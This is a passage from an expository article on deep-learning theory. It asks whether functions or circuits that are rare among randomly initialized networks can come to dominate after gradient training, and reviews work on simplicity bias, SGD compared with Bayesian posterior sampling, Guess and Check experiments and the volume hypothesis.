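# Can Structures Rare at Initialization Come to Dominate After Gradient Training?

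## What it means for a structure to be rare at initialization

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer draws the weights at random, and training then changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Almost no random network does anything useful, so in one sense whatever a trained network can do was very rare at the start. Researchers disagree about how strongly the rarity of a function or internal mechanism among random networks suggests that training will rarely produce it.

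The question comes mainly from the study of generalization, which is how well a network performs on examples outside its training set. Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so an enormous number of functions fit any given training set, and most of them perform badly on other examples. Yet training tends to find one that generalizes. Some researchers attribute this to the random starting point, arguing that most random networks that fit the data also generalize. Others attribute it to the training procedure. The same dispute now appears in arguments about whether training could produce deceptive AI systems.

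### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron adds up the signals that reach it, multiplying each by a weight, and its output depends on how the sum compares with a threshold. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, first set this structure aside and treat the whole network as a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the long list of weights and thresholds. (The word "weights" usually covers both.)

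The starting value of $\theta$ comes from an initialization distribution $p(\theta)$, which is simple in practice. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124,439,808 parameters. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reproduces its training, starting with weights from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.02, or smaller in some layers. Newer models are initialized in much the same way. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives 0.02 as the default in the Hugging Face library for the models it studies.

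Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a training set $S$ of $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the loss is the average error over the examples,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ scores a single answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope, then computes the slopes again. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves effort by estimating them from a random batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples:

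$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The formula has no term for how many random networks compute a given function, so that number can be related to the outcome of training only through the shape of the loss.

### From weights to functions

Every setting of the weights yields one function, and many settings can yield the same one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that takes $\theta$ to its function $f_\theta$ the parameter-function map, $\mathcal{M}$. With this map, a distribution over weights becomes a distribution over functions. The prior probability of $f$ is the chance that a randomly initialized network computes it:

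$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta)=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of every weight setting that computes $f$.

For a small enough network, we can estimate $P(f)$ by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. In samples of up to ten billion random weight settings, some functions recurred, mostly ones with short descriptions (a tendency known as simplicity bias). The observed frequency of a function was inversely proportional to its rank, and from this they estimated that $P(f)$ spans 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated,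 because ten billion samples can directly measure only about ten orders of magnitude.

Larger networks have too many possible inputs for a complete table of outputs, so experimenters identify a function by its outputs on a fixed list of inputs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits on 10,000 MNIST images and recorded their answers on 100 further images. In that experiment, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and about $1.3\times10^{30}$ such functions fit the training data perfectly. If they had recorded answers on 200 images, each of these functions would have split into many rarer ones, so a figure for a function's rarity means little without the list of inputs used to define it.

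The same paper supplies the two probabilities that matter once there is a training set. Suppose one draws random weights again and again, with no gradients at all, and keeps only the networks that fit $S$. The share of these that compute $f$ is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S,\qquad 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $P(S)$ is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. The optimiser probability is the share of actual training runs that end at $f$:

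$$P_{OPT}(f\mid S)=\int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta_f)=f]\;P_{OPT}(\theta_f\mid\theta_i,S)\;p(\theta_i)\,d\theta_i\,d\theta_f.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the starting point and $\theta_f$ is the end point. To estimate this quantity, Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment. They normally stopped training each network as soon as it made no errors on $S$, discarded the runs that never reached zero errors, and counted the outcomes of the rest.

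The optimiser ratio is $P_{OPT}(f\mid S)$ divided by $P_B(f\mid S)$. A ratio above 1 means that training reaches $f$ more often than random sampling of networks that fit $S$ would, and a ratio below 1 means that it does so less often. The ratio depends on the whole training recipe, including the learning rate, batch size and stopping rule. It isolates the optimiser's influence only if training starts from the distribution that defines the prior.

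### A worked example

Suppose a network can compute only three functions, A, B and C, with prior probabilities 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001. The training data rule out A. B and C have a combined prior of $P(S)=0.011$, so the posterior is $0.01/0.011=0.909$ for B and $0.001/0.011=0.091$ for C. Now suppose that 60% of training runs end at C and 40% at B.

| Function | Prior | Posterior | Share of training runs | Optimiser ratio |
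|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| B | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.60 | 6.6 |

C rises 600-fold, from one in a thousand random networks to a majority of trained ones. Most of that increase comes from the data, which ruled out A and so multiplied the probabilities of B and C by $1/0.011$, or about 91. The optimiser then multiplied C's probability by a further 6.6. B also rose, from 1% to 40%, even though the optimiser cut it to less than half its posterior share.

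The architecture and the initialization distribution make B ten times as common as C among random networks. Conditioning on the data leaves the odds of B to C at 10:1, because both functions fit the data. Only the optimiser changed the odds, to 2:3. Someone who knew the priors but nothing about the optimiser would have predicted C in about 9% of runs, which is a poor forecast but far better than the 0.1% that C's prior suggests.

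### Absolute and relative rarity

A function can thus be rare at initialization in two senses. It is absolutely rare if few random networks compute it, meaning $P(f)$ is small. It is relatively rare if few of the random networks that fit the training data compute it, meaning $P_B(f\mid S)$ is small. In the example, C is rare in both senses, while B is absolutely rare but relatively common.

Absolute rarity is a poor predictor of whether training will produce a function, because every function that fits the training set $S$ is rare. Such a function cannot have a prior above $P(S)$, the probability that a random network fits $S$, which is tiny for any realistic training set. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at about 1 in $10^{360,000,000}$. A network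 that had only memorized its training text would also be extremely improbable. If rarity among random networks were enough to rule out a function, training could not produce anything useful.

Relative rarity can at least distinguish the candidates. On the digit task of Mingard and colleagues, functions that fit the training data have an average posterior probability of about $10^{-30}$, yet a few tens of them hold 90% of the total. Whether training preserves these differences depends on how far optimiser ratios are from 1, which has to be measured.

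Relative rarity also changes as the training set grows. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, then compared them using the loss on a small fraction alone. To get a rough size for the region around each solution, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss passed a threshold. Networks trained on more data generalized much better but sat in much smaller regions, which training on the small data set never reached. With more data, nearly all regions shrank, but the large ones shrank faster, so the small regions with good solutions became relatively large.

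This is probably consistent with the rule that data cannot change the odds between two surviving functions. A region around a solution likely holds many functions that agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere, and new examples eliminate most of them from the large regions. The pattern has exceptions on a toy spiral-classification problem and on modular arithmetic, where Fan and colleagues found cases in which the solution that training reached had a smaller region than solutions from larger data sets. Their method also counts only weights reachable in a straight line from the solution, so it underestimates the region's true size.

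### Basins of attraction and low-loss regions

The weight settings that already compute a function C may have low probability at initialization, even if training ends at C from most starting points. The set of starting points from which training ends at C is usually called C's basin of attraction, and $P_{OPT}(C\mid S)$ is by definition the basin's probability under the initialization distribution.

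The identity is exact when training has no randomness of its own. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a map from the starting weights and a sequence of noise, such as batch order and hardware effects, to the final weights. If the noise is fixed, the starting weights alone determine the final weights. If the noise varies, each starting point counts toward a function in proportion to how often training from that point ends at that function.

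Nothing improbable has happened when training usually reaches a function that almost no random network computes. In the example, 60% of random networks lie in C's basin and only 1.1% compute anything other than A, so at least 58.9% compute A but will end up at C. A function's frequencies before and after training measure two different regions of weight space: the networks that already compute it and the networks that training leads to it. Mingard and colleagues argue that the sizes of these regions should roughly track each other when functions differ in prior probability by many orders of magnitude, but they offer this as a heuristic and would not expect it to hold for an arbitrary learning procedure.

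The literature uses "basin" both for a low-loss region and for the set of weights that flows toward one, which causes confusion. Scherlis and Belrose use it only for the second. Kwok and colleagues use "loss basin" for a low-loss region whose points can be joined by straight lines without the loss rising, and Fan and colleagues use "basin volume" for the size of the low-loss region around a solution. "Low-loss region" is a less ambiguous name for the first meaning.

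A basin of attraction also doesn't have to be a compact area around its solution. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training was enough to send two otherwise identical runs to different low-loss regions, though the effect faded quickly as training continued. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning*, argue that basins can interleave at every scale, so that each starting point for one outcome has starting points for other outcomes arbitrarily close by. In their main experiment, an image classifier whose training labels were half noise, changes in the last binary digit of the starting weights led to a different destination in 47.7% of pairs. Such a basin still has a definite probability, but nobody could determine that probability by exploring the neighbourhood of the solution.

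### Weight settings, functions and circuits

The destinations Ly and Gong describe are points in weight space, and networks at different points can still behave similarly. Networks trained from nearly identical starts disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs. This is one reason to specify what is supposed to be rare, such as a region of weight space or a behaviour.

Any single weight setting has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so only regions of weight space can differ in rarity. A function's probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, even if they are scattered across weight space. A circuit is a set of weights and units inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, stresses that a circuit's components act causally on one another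 across layers.

Training can favour some weights over others that compute the same function. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer linear networks to return their input unchanged, using noisy examples. In the one-dimensional case, the network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so every pair with $ab=1$ computes the right function with the same expected loss. SGD quickly reached the curve $ab=1$, then drifted along it until $a=b=1$ or $a=b=-1$. Gradient noise causes this drift. Its average squared size on the curve is $4(a^2+1/a^2)$, which is smallest at those two points. An optimiser ratio for functions would not detect the drift, because every point on the curve computes the same function.

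Circuits complicate this further because many different circuits can compute the same function. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct but interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. A circuit that determines a network's whole output cannot be more common than the function it computes. But a circuit that occupies only a small part of the network can be more common than its function, because the rest of the network may mask its effect on the output, so the function's rarity is no evidence that such a circuit is rare.

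"Dominate" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a structure appears in most training runs, or that it drives the output within one network. To test for the first, researchers train many networks from different random seeds and count how many contain the structure, which is practical for small models but rarely for large ones. They can test for the second in a single network, but they have to intervene in it, for instance by disabling a component and measuring how the output changes.

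A kind of structure can be typical of untrained networks even if each particular form of it is rare. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a small GPT-2-style model, the favourite next token (a word or word fragment) came up 58.5 times as often as in a random baseline. In a 1.2-billion-parameter version, one random seed produced the same token for 10.2% of long inputs, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, while another seed favoured a different token. A strong favourite is typical of that architecture, but which token it is depends on the seed. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style model. Li and colleagues found that traces of these preferences survive extensive training, clearly enough to tell apart two models that differ only in their random start.

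## How random networks favour some functions, and how closely SGD follows

If every optimiser ratio were close to 1, relative rarity would predict the outcome of training, and the optimiser would matter only because it is much faster than drawing random weights. A group at the University of Oxford has argued since 2018 that networks behave roughly like this. They find that random networks compute some functions far more often than others, and that SGD produces the same functions at similar rates.

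### Short descriptions and high probability

Valle Pérez and colleagues start from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$ for a function $f$. No program can compute it for every object, so they use an approximation, $\tilde K(f)$, in their bound:

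$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the parameter-function map but not on $f$. When $a=1$, each extra bit in a function's description halves the highest probability the function can have.

The bound has a short proof if the weights take a finite number of values. An efficient code gives more common functions shorter codewords, so a function with probability $P(f)$ gets a codeword of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. A program that contains the architecture, a decoder and this codeword can reconstruct $f$. So $K(f)$ cannot exceed $\log_2(1/P(f))$ by more than a constant, which rearranges to the bound. For example, a function that one random network in a thousand computes needs a codeword of only ten bits, however complicated it looks.

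Under the bound, complex functions can't be common, but some simple ones may be rare too. For example, a very short program can return a string of binary digits unchanged, yet a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers does not reliably extend this rule to even numbers. The bound also doesn't show that any function is common. Mingard and colleagues point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that it holds even when all functions are equally likely.

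Valle Pérez and colleagues found evidence for a bias toward simple functions in their seven-input network. They measured a function's complexity by compressing its list of 128 outputs with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which records repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical formula. They found a similar relationship between probability and complexity in a four-layer image network, using its answers on 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

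They also derived a prediction about test error. Suppose that training picks functions in exact proportion to the posterior. For a training set $S$ of $m$ examples, the expected error $\epsilon$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

If random networks produced every labelling equally often, $P(S)$ would be $2^{-m}$, and the bound would allow an error of about one half, no better than guessing. With 10,000 examples and a $P(S)$ of $e^{-500}$, it allows only about 5%. Both probabilities are tiny, but the second is about $e^{6431}$ times as large. The absolute rarity of fitting the data therefore indicates how well typical fitting networks generalize, but not whether training will succeed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds were fairly tight and tracked the true error, which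 is indirect evidence that SGD samples fitting functions roughly as the derivation assumes.

### A bias that can be proved

For one very small network, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that a bias exists. Their perceptron multiplies each of $n$ binary inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. It has no adjustable threshold. Let $t$ be the number of possible inputs, out of $2^n$, on which it outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, independently of its size and of the other signs, then

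$$P(t)=2^{-n}\quad\text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 2^n-1.$$

To prove this, they draw the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Each of the $2^n$ sign patterns is equally likely, and each gives a different $t$. For example, a perceptron with two inputs and weights of size 3 and 1 outputs 1 on three of the four possible input combinations when both weights are positive. It outputs 1 on two combinations with weights $(3,-1)$, on one with $(-3,1)$, and on none when both weights are negative.

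Random perceptrons favour lopsided functions because each value of $t$ is equally likely, but some values have many more functions than others. With seven input bits, only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so it has the full probability of 1/128. Seven functions output 1 on exactly one input, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions output 1 on about half the inputs, and those with the same $t$ also share a probability of 1/128.

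Extra layers strengthen this bias if they use ReLU units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Mingard and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks. With enough layers, almost every random network gives the same answer to all inputs. This simplicity bias is little help in telling odd digits from even, because about half the digits should get each answer. The one exception they found is a perceptron whose inputs are $-1$ and $1$ instead of 0 and 1. It splits its answers evenly because opposite inputs get opposite answers, but adding layers soon restores the bias.

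### Changing the bias

Complexity measured on a list of binary outputs doesn't reflect which inputs are similar. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) used continuous inputs instead. They evaluated random networks on a grid of points and decomposed the resulting surface into waves. A function made up mostly of low-frequency waves is simple in that its output changes gradually. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on compressibility, gave closely correlated results.

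Virtually all the random ReLU networks tested computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Networks with other units, such as tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve), computed much more complex functions as the weights or the number of layers grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler for every type of network, while multiplying internal signals together had the opposite effect. Width made no difference. So simplicity bias comes from particular design choices, several of which are standard in current models, and is not a property of neural networks in general.

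Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no such preference. They note that a ReLU network needs precisely adjusted weights to represent a complex function. Random sampling is unlikely to produce those weights, but gradient descent can still find them. Even so, they report that the complexity of an architecture's random networks correlates strongly with that of its trained networks.

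Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They kept the architecture fixed, with ten layers of tanh units and seven binary inputs, and varied only the standard deviation of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$. Large values put the network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the bias towards simple functions weakens. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random starts. Networks with $\sigma_w=8$ generalized much worse than those with $\sigma_w=1$ on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

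Their explanation depends on the number of functions with complexity $K$, which grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each one falls as $2^{-K}$, a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured roughly this at $\sigma_w=1$. At $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by even more and together had most of the probability. Functions that are individually very rare can therefore be common as a group, and training is then likely to end at one of them.

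Larger initial weights change SGD's starting point and gradients as well as the prior, so poor generalization at large $\sigma_w$ does not by itself show that the prior is responsible. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks without modelling the optimiser. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely functions at that level are to fit $m$ random examples. The result reproduced the main trends in the SGD-trained networks across several targets and training-set sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and more layers again worsened generalization, but those systems were too big for the same calculation.

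### A million training runs against a million posterior samples

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares the two distributions function by function. To estimate SGD's distribution, Mingard and colleagues ran SGD a million times on the odd-or-even digit task, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units.

The posterior is harder to sample, because it is impractical to keep drawing random weights until a network happens to fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. Each unit in a very wide random network adds up many small random contributions, and such sums follow a bell curve. In the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs on any fixed list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, whose correlations depend on the architecture and on how similar the inputs are. There is an exact formula for updating a normal distribution on known values,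 so they could fix the outputs on the training images close to their correct values, draw outputs for the 100 test images, and convert each to "odd" or "even" by its sign. They drew a million of these samples as well.

The same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability under both methods. Their individual probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, so their optimiser ratios lie roughly between 0.1 and 10. This is close agreement, because posterior probabilities on such tasks can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. But the range includes the ratio of 6.6 from the worked example above, which was enough to make a 9% function the most common outcome.

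Agreement was much weaker when 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. In this table, "shared functions" are those that appeared in both samples.

| | All labels correct | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test images | 100 | 50 |
| Mean test error, training runs | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Mean test error, posterior samples | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Shared functions' share of training runs | 97.70% | 24.3% |
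| Shared functions' share of the posterior | 99.96% | 99.3% |

With noisy labels, training still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but most runs ended on functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a flatter posterior, in which no small group of functions is overwhelmingly more probable than the rest, so smaller influences on the optimiser have more effect. If so, rarity should predict what training finds well when candidates differ enormously in posterior probability, but poorly when their probabilities are close.

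The correlation with correct labels also appeared with four optimisers besides plain SGD. Besides digits, it appeared on film reviews, radar measurements of the ionosphere, and pictures of clothing classified by image networks. Adding a layer that improves image recognition raised the probability of the most common one-error function under both methods. On the digit task, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images made the correlation much stronger.

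The optimiser's settings still affected the error. With the Adam optimiser and a different loss function, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the mean error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior does not depend on either setting. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair if the question is why networks generalize at all, but they would probably matter more to an engineer trying to halve an error rate.

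### What the comparison cannot show

If functions are told apart by only 100 test images, a network that errs only on some unusual kind of image would count as the same function as one that never errs. Finer distinctions quickly become impractical, because doubling the test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, from a million to a trillion.

For the same reason, the experiment can measure the optimiser ratio only for functions that are fairly common under at least one of the methods. Suppose a function has a posterior probability of $10^{-20}$ and SGD reaches it with a probability of $10^{-10}$. Its optimiser ratio is ten billion, but a million training runs would almost certainly miss it. For functions with many test errors, Mingard and colleagues could calculate approximate posterior probabilities, which fell exponentially with the number of errors, but they could only conjecture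 that SGD follows the same pattern.

There are signs of larger ratios just below that level. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions absent from the posterior sample. That sample of a million draws contained at most about 1,300 distinct functions: the 913 shared ones and no more than 400 others, because the others made up only 0.04% of the draws. A standard estimate of the probability missed by a sample is the number of items that appeared exactly once divided by the sample size. Here that is at most 0.13%, so SGD landed on the missing functions at least 17 times as often as the posterior would suggest.

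Some of that excess may come from the Gaussian process and not from SGD. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks with small random thresholds, whereas the trained networks were wide but finite, and their thresholds started at exactly zero. The difference in width may matter little, because in the 2025 paper SGD-trained networks with only 40 units per layer closely matched a posterior calculated for infinite width, although only on the small Boolean task.

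### The objection from feature learning

Infinite width may also remove an essential part of training, the learning of internal features. When an infinitely wide random network of the standard kind is conditioned on training data, only the last layer's distribution changes. Ordinary networks also adjust their early layers during training, and often develop useful features, such as a unit that responds to cars. Critics therefore argue that SGD and the Gaussian process fit data by different mechanisms, and probably favour different functions on tasks where features matter.

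Mingard has replied that the Gaussian process is only a tool for measuring how much volume each function occupies near the starting point. Drawing every layer at random and keeping the networks that fit gives the same distribution over functions as freezing the early layers at random values and drawing only the last layer, if each frozen draw is weighted by how often it leads to a fit. On this view, features matter because they let a narrow network express functions it otherwise couldn't, but they don't change which of the fitting functions it tends to reach.

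The equivalence holds for random sampling, but it applies to trained networks only if SGD behaves like random sampling, which is disputed. Mingard and colleagues were more accommodating in 2025, writing that SGD likely enables feature learning, which probably helps explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also attributed much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases that the optimiser introduces.

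### Why SGD would follow the posterior, and newer tests

Gradient descent samples from the posterior if one adds the right amount of random noise to every step and runs it long enough. Scherlis and Belrose point out that this takes unrealistically long, and that the distribution SGD produces also departs from the posterior on small scales. They think real networks probably don't sample from the posterior exactly. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (one that rescales the influence of the loss) with a correction for regions that are hard to reach.

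Mingard and colleagues prefer an analogy from evolution that doesn't assume the process reaches equilibrium. Random mutation tends to find common structures first because more genetic sequences produce them. In RNA, for example, evolved shapes appear roughly in proportion to how often random sequences fold into them. Training that stops at the first perfect fit might work similarly, though they say the comparison needs further study.

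Theory gives mixed support to the volume hypothesis, the related claim that solutions that generalize well fill most of the volume that fits the training data. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a supporting result by Buzaglo and colleagues, who showed that if a narrow network generated the labels, typical random networks that fit them also generalize, because a larger network can represent the narrow one in many redundant ways. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model, the hypothesis holds for networks that are deep relative to their width but fails for networks that are wide relative to their depth.

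Experiments on finite networks have also conflicted. Drawing random weights until a network fitted the data gave poor generalization, while simulations that estimated volumes supported the hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these experiments used training sets of different sizes. They estimated how many settings of a simplified, binary network produce each combination of training and test accuracy, a method that does not use the Gaussian process. Across several architectures and datasets, gradient-based learning generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage usually shrank as the training set grew. The correlation that Mingard and colleagues measured tightened between 1,000 and 20,000 digits, which is consistent with this trend.

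## Random sampling compared with gradient descent

Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with a posterior calculated for infinitely wide networks, which leaves open whether finite networks behave the same way. A more direct test is to draw random weights for a finite network until it fits the training data, repeat this many times, and compare the accepted networks with trained ones. The first experiments of this kind led to opposite conclusions, and later work has tried to explain why.

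### Guess and Check

The usual name for this kind of random sampling is Guess and Check. It rejects only networks that fail to fit the training set $S$, so each network it accepts is a direct draw from the Bayesian posterior.

A random network fits the training set $S$ with probability $P(S)$, so random sampling needs an average of $1/P(S)$ draws to find one that fits. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses coin flips as a baseline. Random guesses between two classes fit $n$ images with probability $2^{-n}$, so one success takes an average of 65,536 attempts for 16 images and about 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks can do worse than coin flips on very small training sets, because many of them give the same answer to every input.

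In theory, the average number of draws Guess and Check needs is at most one divided by the true rule's prior probability, because a network that computes the true rule fits every correctly labelled training set. Pakman and colleagues describe how Berchenko and Buzaglo's group turned this bound into an argument about generalization. If the true rule is simple enough to have a fairly high prior probability, Guess and Check stops after few draws, so a bad function has few chances to fit the data by luck. For image recognition, the bound is much too high to be useful, so experiments with Guess and Check have used two classes and very few training images, usually no more than 32.

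### The volume hypothesis and its first test

Earlier evidence suggested that the choice of optimiser matters little. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient-based methods and two that use no gradients. The networks from all 13 methods generalized far better than a linear model, so the shape of the loss seemed largely responsible.

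Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and removed the optimiser. They ran Guess and Check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. Their network, a version of the early digit-recognising design LeNet, had over 10,000 weights and could fit the training images perfectly while getting 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the randomly drawn networks reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions fill most of the volume that fits the data, so even a random search will usually find one.

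Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with Guess and Check only among networks with similar losses, calculated after rescaling each network's weights to a standard size. They rescaled the weights because, once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number lowers the loss without changing any answer. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the matching, because Guess and Check mostly finds solutions with higher losses. But SGD works by lowering the loss, so matching networks by loss removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

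For larger training sets and more classes, searches that change the weights a little at a time without gradients also found solutions that generalized about as well as SGD's. According to the slides, this result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because such searches don't sample solutions in proportion to their volume.

### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the Guess and Check experiment and traced much of the apparent tie between SGD and Guess and Check to SGD's starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that perfectly fitted 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8% when SGD's starting weights were drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, as Chiang and colleagues had done. SGD averaged 96.3% with Kaiming initialization, a standard method that adjusts the weights to the size of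 each layer.

Weights between $-1$ and $1$ are too large for this network. They produce large outputs, so the loss falls almost to zero as soon as all the training images are on the correct side of the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to the other. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD effectively stops while the boundary is still close to some of the images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect which networks pass the test in Guess and Check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number in a ReLU network rescales the outputs without changing the answers.

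Peleg and Hein also used SGD to train Guess and Check solutions further. They started with 500 random networks that already classified all 16 training images correctly, and mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Since the networks already fitted the training data, the optimiser must have caused the improvement. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD prefers occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

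Mingard and colleagues may have found closer agreement between random sampling and SGD partly because they normally stopped training at the first perfect fit, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data. Early stopping can't explain everything, though, because SGD with standard starting weights already outperformed Guess and Check after a single pass. Peleg and Hein also used much smaller training sets, with 16 images rather than 10,000.

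### Width and depth

If random and trained networks respond differently to a change in architecture, the optimiser is probably part of the reason. Peleg and Hein used this reasoning to study network size. Their versions of LeNet for MNIST had between 198 and 43,746 weights, and they repeated the main tests on a fully connected network and a small residual network.

Wider networks generalized better when SGD trained them. Under Guess and Check, width made almost no difference to test accuracy or to the probability of fitting the data, apart from a small improvement for the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The benefit of width therefore came from the optimiser, which found solutions with larger margins. An image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. If $g(x)$ is the difference between the network's two outputs for image $x$, and $L$ is the steepest rate at which that difference can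 change, then

$$\text{margin}(x)\ge\frac{|g(x)|}{L},$$

because the difference cannot reach zero over a shorter distance. Peleg and Hein estimated $L$ from the slopes at the training and test images. As width increased, margins grew strongly under SGD but only slightly under Guess and Check.

Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks also did better under Guess and Check. Peleg and Hein attribute this to how Chiang's group rescaled the loss, using the size of the weights, which affects wide and narrow networks differently. When Peleg and Hein matched networks by that measure, random networks improved with width, but they got worse with width when matched by the slope-based measure.

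Extra layers, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of random networks and made them less likely to fit the data, while SGD's accuracy fell or stayed the same. Since the two methods behaved similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the drop to the architecture. This finding may apply only to tiny training sets, and the theorems in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* give the opposite result for depth in matrix factorization.

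Even the narrowest LeNet could generalize well when SGD trained it on 400 images. The resulting weights would also have fitted a small subset of those images, but SGD did not find solutions that good when trained on the subset alone. Fan and colleagues found the same on MNIST. So SGD can outperform random sampling and still fail to find much better solutions that fit the same data.

### Estimating volume by simulated motion

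For larger training sets, researchers need a way to measure regions that random draws would never hit. Physicists have a similar problem with rare states of matter, and the volume experiments borrow their methods and terms. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimates this entropy for a small, fully connected network that classifies points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, the highest-entropy ones had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

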